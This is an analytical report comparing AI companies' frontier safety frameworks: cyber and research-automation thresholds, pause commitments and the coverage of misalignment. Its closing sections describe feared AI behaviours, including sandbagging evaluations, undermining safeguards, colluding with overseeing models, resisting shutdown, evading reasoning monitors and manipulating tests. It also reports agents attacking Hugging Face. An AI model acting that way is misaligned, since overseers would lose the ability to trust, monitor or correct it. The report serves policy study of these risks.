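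To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues propose converting them into expected annual harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The method makes hidden assumptions explicit, but many of the values are the researchers' own guesses, especially the effect of restricting access to a model. The comparison needs so many extra figures that readers can tell little from two companies' published wording about whether they would act at the same point.

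Two models released in April 2026 illustrate the divergence. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten when tested by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but any it took were voluntary, so an outsider could not have predicted them from the policy.

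Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a counterpart to OpenAI's upper cyber level. That mattered little while no model had reached it, but on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to do so. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. Under the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, the same ability would cross no threshold at Anthropic and at most a general one at Google DeepMind.

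Some of this divergence is recent. Stelling and colleagues note that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, which the company merged into one general definition in version 3.0. OpenAI's wording may also change, because the company is rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

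None of these differences breaks the Seoul commitments. But biology and cyberattacks have the same standing in the Seoul text, and companies agree far more on biology, which suggests that agreement on content has causes other than the template. Biological thresholds may be easier to agree on because a novice making a known pathogen is a fairly definite event, while cyberattacks range from ordinary fraud to the disruption of a power grid.

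### How firmly companies promise to stop

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring its risk below their threshold. METR counts every version of this promise equally, but the wording varies widely. Microsoft writes that it "will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon makes a firm promise about deployment only. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and Naver acknowledges that "in theory" there may be cases in which it should not deploy a system. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

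Companies also differ in who can override the rule. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also gives its leadership the final decision on deployment, including whether to accept any remaining risk, so such a promise restrains staff more than it restrains the chief executive.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. Under version 2.2, if the company could not implement the required safeguards, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model with comparable or greater capabilities until its security met the required standard. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of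 what other developers did.

Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anterola and colleagues quote one of its arguments, that safety is "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one developer stops and the others continue, the danger may remain while the careful company loses influence. But if every developer waits for the others, nobody stops, which is what the Seoul promise was meant to prevent. Each company made the promise for itself, with no exception for what its competitors might do, so on a plain reading, a policy without a unilateral pause falls short of it.

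The history of this commitment weakens the case for strong template influence. Anthropic promised to pause in 2023, before either template existed, and removed the unilateral part of the promise 21 months after the Seoul summit. Removing Anthropic from METR's list of companies with conditions for halting development would leave seven of twelve companies on it and raise the disagreement share from 0.48 to 0.53. Anthropic is only one company, but it wrote the first framework, and others have had reason to study its policy.

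A weaker exception for competition had already appeared in several frameworks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause on "marginal risk", the additional risk from its own model when others are already available. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors in version 3.0. The Seoul text contains no such exception, so the four companies arrived at related wording without a template, perhaps because they read one another's policies or face the same commercial pressure.

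Companies have also weakened other commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 framework with its August version and found that the company had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Both frameworks still cover these topics, so a measure that only counts whether a topic is covered would show no change.

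### What SaferAI's scores add, and what they hide

Stelling and colleagues' study is the most detailed attempt to score the twelve frameworks. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's response. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

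Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in total. A score of 10% means that the company barely acknowledged the matter, 50% that it addressed it moderately well, and 100% that it met the highest standard. Vague promises lowered the score. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers scored only the frameworks, so that companies that publish many other documents would not have an advantage.

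Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This does not invalidate G42's score, but G42 may have known better than other companies what SaferAI would look for when assessing the frameworks.

The scores on prescribed matters are mostly low:

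- **Risk tolerance.** This is the nearest equivalent to the Seoul request to say when a risk becomes intolerable. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest were below 10%.
- **Capability thresholds.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for thresholds in words, at 50%. Eight companies scored 10% or less for thresholds in numbers.
- **Halting.** Four companies reached 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI), and the other eight scored 25% or less.
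- **Decisions to proceed.** Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model.
- **Security measures.** Scores ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon.

On halting, xAI is in the top group even though the researchers call its commitment heavily hedged, while Microsoft, which makes one of the plainest promises to pause, is in the lower group. The criterion may reward procedural detail as well as firmness. On security, METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover the protection of model weights, but xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues gave xAI no credit because it does not describe those standards.

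SaferAI's overall scores measure each framework's distance from an ideal, so frameworks with similar scores can fall short in different ways. Eight of the twelve score 20% or less, but that doesn't make them alike. Magic and Naver, for example, score 11% and 10% and differ on four of the nine elements in METR's inventory. Magic has thresholds, weight security and conditions for halting development, which Naver lacks, while Naver has a condition for halting deployment that METR does not find at Magic. Anthropic and Microsoft are 16 points apart, yet METR finds all nine elements in both.

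The high standard also narrows the range of scores. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so nearly all of them score zero on that criterion. Criteria like this lower every total without separating the companies. The same twelve documents would probably have scored further apart under an easier standard.

The study contains a better sign of divergence. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had for each criterion. The best actual framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The gap of 20 percentage points exists because other companies do better than Anthropic on many individual criteria. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five developers that the researchers consider leaders in capability.

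The gap is widest for governance, where the best combination would score 75% and the best single framework scores 49%. Governance also has the widest range between companies, from 7% to 49%, although METR's closest category, accountability, has a disagreement share of 0. Some of that range comes from matters outside the Seoul commitments, such as risk culture. But companies did promise in Seoul to assign responsibilities. Only Microsoft, which scores 75%, clearly designates who owns each risk, and seven companies score 10% or less. The companies also promised to explain the role of outsiders, where G42 scores 90% for committing to annual external audits and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI score 10% each.

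## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

AI research automation is the clearest omission from the two government templates, so if the templates shaped what companies wrote, the frameworks should differ most on this topic.

### Half of the companies have a threshold

In the passages that METR collected in December 2025, six of the twelve companies define a threshold for research automation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Because the other six do not, 36 of the 66 pairs of frameworks (6 × 6) disagree, a share of 0.55, which is the highest possible with twelve frameworks.

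Stricter or more generous coding would give almost the same figure. Magic calls its capability levels illustrative, and a stricter coder who excluded it would get a count of five and a share of 0.53. Meta sets no threshold, but it says its evaluations consider how automated research could strengthen a model's other abilities. Including Meta would raise the count to seven, and the share would again be 0.53.

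The eight prescribed elements averaged 0.23, and capability thresholds of any kind came to 0.41. The second comparison is a little unfair, because only a company that has capability thresholds can have one for research automation. Thresholds for other specific dangers are a better benchmark. Nine companies have a biological threshold (0.41) and seven have one for cyberattacks (0.53), compared with six for research automation.

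The contrast with biology is sharper when Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which have no capability thresholds, are excluded. All nine remaining companies have a biological threshold, seven have a cyber threshold and six have one for research automation. The share of company pairs in which only one company has the threshold is 0 for biology, 0.39 for cyber and 0.50 for research automation.

The split also largely matches which companies answered the UK Government's 2023 request for policies. Of the six that answered, all but Meta have a research-automation threshold, while only Magic has one among the other six. Within each group, a third of the pairs of companies disagree on whether to have a threshold, compared with 72% of the pairs that cross groups. The UK paper gave no advice on these thresholds, so it cannot explain the split. A similar split on misalignment, where UK officials did give advice,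 would therefore be poor evidence that the advice worked.

### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

Companies define the threshold by the work a model could take over from people, by how much faster AI progress becomes, or by both. The table summarises the wording METR quotes. "Effective scaling" means growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Company | Work the model could take over | Speed of progress |
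|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Lower threshold: everything an entry-level, remote-only researcher does | Upper threshold: "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| OpenAI (version 2) | High: as much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
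| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Everything done by any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Magic | The work of high-level machine learning researchers | Dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
| Microsoft | Critical: the whole research pipeline, at a fraction of the labour cost | Major acceleration, as part of the same condition |
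| Amazon | The research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk | None |

A model could do all the work of the junior researcher in Anthropic's threshold and still be far from running the entire pipeline in Amazon's. The companies also give different reasons for concern. Google DeepMind treats research automation as a misuse risk, in which someone uses a model to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* cites the concern that self-improving AI could become harder for people to control.

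Anthropic has revised its threshold most often. It first added one in October 2024, going beyond the template it had signed at the Seoul summit five months earlier. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original speed condition, which was that effective training compute grows as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into the two levels in the table.

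Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026, kept the threshold of two years' progress in one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve because doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress. It gave the example of a year when computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

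Anthropic changed the wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy no longer has the entry-level standard. Anthropic now asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or whether AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, but on 1 September it was still judging its Astra model by the existing one.

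### How two different speeds give the same extra progress

Anterola and colleagues argue that the three leading developers have already implicitly accepted a common minimum. They compared Anthropic's version 3.2, from April 2026, with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions in the table. Their argument concerns only the speed conditions, which are double the normal rate for Anthropic, five times the 2024 rate for OpenAI, and "substantially accelerating" for Google DeepMind.

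The researchers compare Anthropic and OpenAI by how far each condition would take a company ahead of trend. Suppose that capability normally grows exponentially at a yearly rate r₀. If the rate rises to r for a period of Δ years, capability ends up higher than it would have been by a factor of

e^((r − r₀)Δ)

Let r be the exponential growth rate of capability and r₀ its baseline. Anthropic's condition is r = 2r₀ for one year, which multiplies capability by e^(r₀) beyond baseline growth. OpenAI's is r = 5r₀ for m months, which multiplies it by e^(4r₀ × m/12), or e^(r₀m/3). The two are equal when m = 3. If capability grows linearly instead, the extra gains are r₀ and 4r₀ × m/12, which are also equal at three months.

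A company makes 12 extra months of progress whether it works at five times normal speed for three months or at twice normal speed for a year. In the first case it makes 15 months of progress instead of three, and in the second it makes 24 instead of 12.

The algebra is correct, but it rests on two assumptions that the researchers state. One is that OpenAI's "several months" means three. Each further month at fivefold speed adds four months of extra progress, so if OpenAI meant six months, its threshold would require 24 extra months, twice as many as Anthropic's. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold is reached, which implies roughly seven months at fivefold speed.

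The other assumption is that AI progress in 2024 matched the average rate for 2018 to 2024. If it was faster, OpenAI's threshold multiplies a higher baseline rate than Anthropic's. If the 2024 rate was one and a half times the longer average, OpenAI's 12 extra months of progress would equal 18 of Anthropic's.

Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's fivefold speed as the common minimum, although it is the higher of the two, because under their assumptions any acceleration fast enough for OpenAI is also fast enough for Anthropic. A company that runs at fivefold speed for three months and at normal speed for the other nine makes 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress in a year, which meets Anthropic's threshold of doubling. A company that runs at double speed all year also meets Anthropic's threshold but never reaches OpenAI's. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could therefore object that the common minimum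 triggers too early.

However, the two conditions can give different amounts of warning even when they describe equal progress. Anthropic's condition applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so the company could act on a forecast. OpenAI's speed condition is met only after months of acceleration, which is why OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist.

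Google DeepMind's wording fits the common minimum because it is vague. The company gives neither a multiple nor a duration, so "substantially accelerating" could mean one and a half times the normal speed or ten times. Only the other two companies have said anything precise enough to agree or disagree with.

Anthropic's latest revision also weakens the match. Anterola and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, 12 days after version 3.4 took effect, but worked from version 3.2. Anthropic's threshold now requires progress at double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that fastest rate were 1.5 times the 2024 rate, doubling it would take 36 months of progress, at the 2024 pace, within a year. Three months at OpenAI's fivefold speed and nine at 1.5 times the 2024 rate would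 yield only 28.5 months of progress. A company could then cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's, and Anthropic would no longer have implicitly accepted the proposed minimum.

### The common floor and Claude Mythos Preview

The proposed floor is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Such an index remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard, and Epoch can add new ones.

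An auditor would subtract an earlier model's score from that of the company's latest frontier model, then divide the difference by the time between their releases. The auditor would then divide this rate, in points per year, by the company's rate in a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The period has to stay fixed because a baseline that included recent years would rise along with any steady acceleration, and the ratio might never reach five. If the two releases are less than three months apart, the auditor would go back to an older model so that the gap is at least three months.

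The researchers tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026. They used these scores, which they read off a document from Anthropic and describe as imprecise:

| Model | ECI score | Days before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 |

Opus 4.6 is too recent to satisfy the three-month rule, so the comparison uses Opus 4.5. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.58 points a year. For the baseline, the researchers used the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days, or 16.36 points a year. The recent rate is 2.66 times the baseline because Anthropic made the same 16-point gain in 134 days instead of 357.

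Mythos Preview is therefore well below the floor, which it would have needed a score of about 175 to reach. Using Opus 4.6 as the earlier model, and ignoring the three-month rule, raises the ratio only to 3.29. If misreading the scores had shifted each gain by one point, the ratio would be between about 2.3 and 3.0, still below the floor.

That whole range is above Anthropic's twofold speed and below OpenAI's fivefold speed, even though the two companies' conditions, as written, may require the same extra progress.

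### Why a ratio above two is not enough for Anthropic

Anthropic's condition applies to a full year, but the 2.66 ratio covers only 134 days. In that time the company moved 223 days ahead of its old pace, or a little over seven months, and the condition requires twelve. To complete a doubling within a year of Opus 4.5's release, progress in the remaining 231 days would have to run at about 1.6 times the old rate. Anthropic could have decided that this was likely, since its policy allows for expected acceleration, but the ratio alone does not establish whether it was.

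The calculation's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. It uses Claude models from March 2024 and February 2025, a period closer to OpenAI's reference year than to anything in Anthropic's policy. Version 3.2 compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. Nobody can observe that rate directly, and it would be lower than the measured baseline if AI tools were already speeding up the company's work in 2024.

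The most important obstacle is attribution, because version 3.2 requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If Anthropic had hired more people or bought more chips, the ratio could be 2.66 with no help from AI. The policy has this requirement because acceleration can reinforce itself when better models produce better models, whereas a company that doubles its computing budget has to find the money again to repeat the effect.

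Anterola and colleagues accept that their floor matches the companies' thresholds only if AI is driving the acceleration. They suggest checking whether benchmarks of research ability are rising unusually fast, and whether the computing power used for training or experiments has jumped. They also argue that the cause of the acceleration may matter less than it seems, because any faster progress increases the other dangers. A government deciding how quickly to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks might agree, but the floor would then be a general warning about the pace of AI rather than a translation of what the three companies wrote.

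Anthropic moved in the other direction in July 2026. Its staff had considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are diminishing. Version 3.4 does not count this as crossing the threshold, since the two trends might continue to cancel each other out. Anthropic now also requires that the trend seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas version 3.2 required only that it could. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

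A model's score on the index reflects research done before the model existed, so Mythos Preview's 161 points are evidence of how much its predecessors helped, but not much evidence of how much Mythos Preview will help. Anthropic calculated the scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's published scores. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to examine models before release.

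### What each company must do at the threshold

The companies' responses differ more than their definitions. OpenAI makes the strongest promise to stop, committing to halt at the Critical level, but says the least about what happens next. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that version 2 did not yet specify the safeguards for that level. At the High level, OpenAI relies partly on safeguards at release. These matter less for automated AI research than for bioweapons, because a model can speed up its developer's research without reaching a customer.

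Google DeepMind links its acceleration threshold to security level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Stronger security fits the company's description of the danger as misuse, because it prevents a thief from using the model to start a rival research programme, but it does little about acceleration within Google itself.

Anthropic gives the most detail. Under version 3.4, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will systematically test the goals and habits of its Claude models, and build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It will also run "moonshot" projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had already launched these projects by April 2026, without waiting for the threshold.

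Alongside these plans, Anthropic publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed users could not cause a catastrophe with its models, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not either. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

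Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay development still depend on the research-automation threshold, because they apply only when a model that crosses it, which the company calls "highly capable," is involved. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is already containing the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

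### What the companies have found so far

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, treating the threshold as close enough to justify one.

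Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the entire policy, giving up its lower threshold just as its models were approaching it. The timing may look suspicious, but a more charitable explanation is that a model could do a junior researcher's job without setting off the runaway acceleration that most worries Anthropic. Even so, version 3.4 has no substitute for an early warning at the lower level, and the company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

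OpenAI found in April 2025 that its o3 and o4-mini models were below the High level for self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that, a year later, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the documentation for GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had examined. The post recommends an independent test based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Development would halt when the time horizon reached two months. But METR's current tasks are nearly exhausted, as Anterola and colleagues observe, so the test would first require much longer ones.

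OpenAI's public statements since then suggest that it is moving towards the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed "rapid progress in our internal research" among the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* put an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals. That is close to the leading indicator for the Critical level in OpenAI's own framework, so the company is trying to build something that the framework treats as grounds for a halt.

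### Agreement without a template

The frameworks of twelve companies split evenly on whether to set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, as predicted for a topic on which government templates were silent. But the three leading developers all set one and define it partly by the speed of AI progress, although no government had suggested the threshold or that way of defining it.

The second result shows that leading companies can converge without official guidance, but their thresholds match exactly only if researchers read "several months" as three, treat two baselines as one and count a phrase without numbers as agreement. The companies share a concern about AI progress that speeds itself up, but they have not agreed on how much acceleration is too much, how to measure it or what to do about it.

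OpenAI has since asked for such an agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Any developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing one. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The idea follows a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

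These thresholds would mark levels of capability, so nobody would need to measure how fast progress was or determine whether AI had caused it. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. An index of benchmarks that anyone can run would be easier to audit.

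Among the six companies without a threshold, the gap matters more at Meta and xAI, which build frontier models, than at Cohere and Naver, which are unlikely to be the first to automate AI research. xAI lists loss of control as a major risk, but its stated criterion is how often a model lies on an honesty benchmark, and a model could pass that test while doing most of the company's research.

Gaps in some companies' frameworks can also weaken the safeguards at others. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions, and delay its own work to do so, only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have the risk under control. A competitor without a threshold for research automation has not committed to looking for that capability, so it is less likely to produce the evidence that Anthropic's promise depends on.

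## How frameworks treat misalignment and deceptive alignment

Officials came closer to giving advice on misalignment than on the other three neglected areas, because the UK paper asked companies to test whether their models were controllable. If the templates shaped the frameworks, companies should therefore differ less on misalignment than on AI research automation.

### Five of the twelve frameworks cover it

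Companies write about misalignment using several terms with different meanings. "Loss of control" is an outcome in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, "deception" is a behavior, and "autonomy" is a capability. An autonomous model may have no objectionable aims. The count here includes a framework if its developer addresses models that might deceive people, resist control or pursue aims of their own, whichever term the developer uses.

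Five frameworks address misalignment or related risks. According to METR's inventory, Google DeepMind lists misalignment as a risk, xAI and Naver list loss of control, and OpenAI has categories for models that mislead evaluators or undermine safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had no separate entry for misalignment, but the company had to make a written case about it once a model crossed the first research-automation threshold.

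Five of the twelve companies cover misalignment and seven do not, so 35 of the 66 pairs disagree, a share of 0.53. Naver is the weakest case among the five, because METR quotes no test or threshold behind its mention of loss of control. Counting Naver with the other side lowers the share to 0.48. Keeping Naver and adding Microsoft and Magic, which have thresholds for autonomy, raises the count to seven and leaves the share at 0.53. Of the nine companies that have capability thresholds of any kind, four cover misalignment and five do not, the most even split possible.

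Fewer companies deal with deceptive alignment. None of the company passages METR quotes contains the term, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe the danger. With two companies out of twelve covering it, the disagreement share is 0.30, which looks like fairly good agreement only because the other ten left the matter out. Including Anthropic's current policy would raise the count to three. xAI comes close but does not count, because it tests whether a model lies under pressure, which a model can do without having any aims to hide.

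### The seven that leave it out

Meta's and G42's frameworks are the most strictly limited to misuse. Both cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta's also covers chemical weapons. They describe these dangers in terms of what a model would help someone do. Amazon adds AI research automation, but largely as a route to the same dangers. Cohere and NVIDIA also list discriminatory results, and Cohere lists insecure code. These are faults in a model's output that can occur even if the model has no aims of its own.

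Microsoft and Magic would notice some of the abilities that make a misaligned model dangerous, but neither has promised to find out whether a model is misaligned. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category has a High level for a model that can complete several days' worth of general human work alone. Magic describes a model that could pay for copies of itself through cybercrime, but only if it is given access to its own weights and "prompted to do so". OpenAI's self-replication category, by contrast, includes a model that acts "at its own initiative".

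These omissions would matter less if the companies had a procedure for finding dangers not on their lists. But Stelling and colleagues report that most of the twelve score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A company may still test for misalignment without mentioning it in its framework, so the count of public commitments could understate what its researchers do.

### Little sign of the UK request

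Of the six companies that answered the UK government's 2023 request, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover misalignment, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do not. Among the other six companies, only Naver and xAI cover it. If the UK advice on controllability had worked, the first group should now agree on misalignment more than the second, but nine of its 15 pairs disagree, compared with eight of 15 in the second.

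Arguably, a company could satisfy the UK paper just by testing for autonomous abilities. By that looser standard, Microsoft and Magic would also count, and the figures would be eight of 15 pairs for the first group and nine of 15 for the second. A difference of one pair in either direction is too small to support a conclusion.

The two templates score the same for biological weapons and misalignment on the four-step scale of detail, yet eleven companies cover biological or chemical weapons and only five cover misalignment. The amount of detail in the templates therefore can't explain why companies agreed on the first danger and disagreed on the second.

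Covering misalignment is also less closely tied to having a research-automation threshold than one might expect. Three of the six companies with such a threshold cover misalignment, as do two of the six without one. The even splits on the two topics therefore divide the companies rather differently, so each is partly separate evidence of divergence.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, mainly addressed misuse. When releasing version 2.0, the company announced an approach to "deceptive alignment", which it described as the risk of "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This description is broader than the term's usual meaning, since a model could undermine control openly.

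Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model at Level 1 has enough "situational awareness" to use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and enough "stealth" to get round basic oversight, that without further safeguards "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". At Level 2, the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

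For Level 1 the company suggested automated monitoring of that reasoning. For Level 2 it offered only "future work". It called the whole section "illustrative only" and, unlike for its other thresholds, gave no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. The company would not have been obliged to do anything if a model had reached either level.

That changed in April 2026 with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which keeps the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renames it the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Once a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment. Before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company must conclude that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would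 make it dangerous. The company can continue developing the model in the meantime.

The new level has consequences, but it ranks lower. Version 3.0 listed the definition, at least as an illustration, among the "critical" levels, which concern severe harm. It is now a "tracked" level, a grade the company introduced for harm that is significant but not severe. The company dropped Level 2 and now relies on its two research-automation thresholds for severe misalignment risk. A model that could evade monitoring of its written reasoning, but could not automate or greatly accelerate research, would therefore stay in the lower grade, where the company does not require the structured argument known as a safety case.

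### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three "tracked" categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers misalignment under separate "research categories", whose wording METR reproduces. Two of these are close to deceptive alignment. "Sandbagging" is the ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". "Undermining safeguards" is the "ability and propensity for the model to act to undermine safeguards placed on it", for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it or planting weaknesses in safety code.

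Two more categories concern what such a model could do. One is long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long sequence of actions that amounts to something like a cyberattack without human direction. The other is the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown.

OpenAI says it keeps some abilities on this second list because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards the company relies on elsewhere. The second reason is an odd one for treating abilities more lightly, because a model that can fake its evaluation results could also hide that it had crossed a tracked threshold. The research categories have no High or Critical level, so even a clear finding of sandbagging would not by itself trigger the halt that a Critical rating requires.

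The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered version 2 a large improvement on alignment, which the previous version had covered in a single sentence. But the post judged the suggested safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objected that OpenAI did not specify how much assurance its safeguards had to provide.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific regulatory obligations, covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, and includes all four in its section on risk tiers. OpenAI was therefore willing to grade the risk of loss of control when it wrote for a regulator, though it had left that risk ungraded in its voluntary framework.

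In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI cited the incident as one of its reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

### Anthropic's written argument

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it went beyond its old requirement for a written case. It promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the research-automation threshold.

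Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has had a separate threshold, which version 3.4 calls "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for pursuing goals independently and for "subterfuge". A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used widely inside AI companies. These systems might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

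At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a governance research centre, lists this among the things Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do. The promise is modest because it commits Anthropic only to disclosure, whereas the same list commits it to keeping specific protections in place at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

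Anthropic sets the more demanding standard in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it says a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Early on, the argument can be simple and depend mostly on what the model cannot do. Later it would probably have to combine restrictions on the model, monitoring, tests showing that the model could not commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no propensity to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but won't guarantee it, partly because models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

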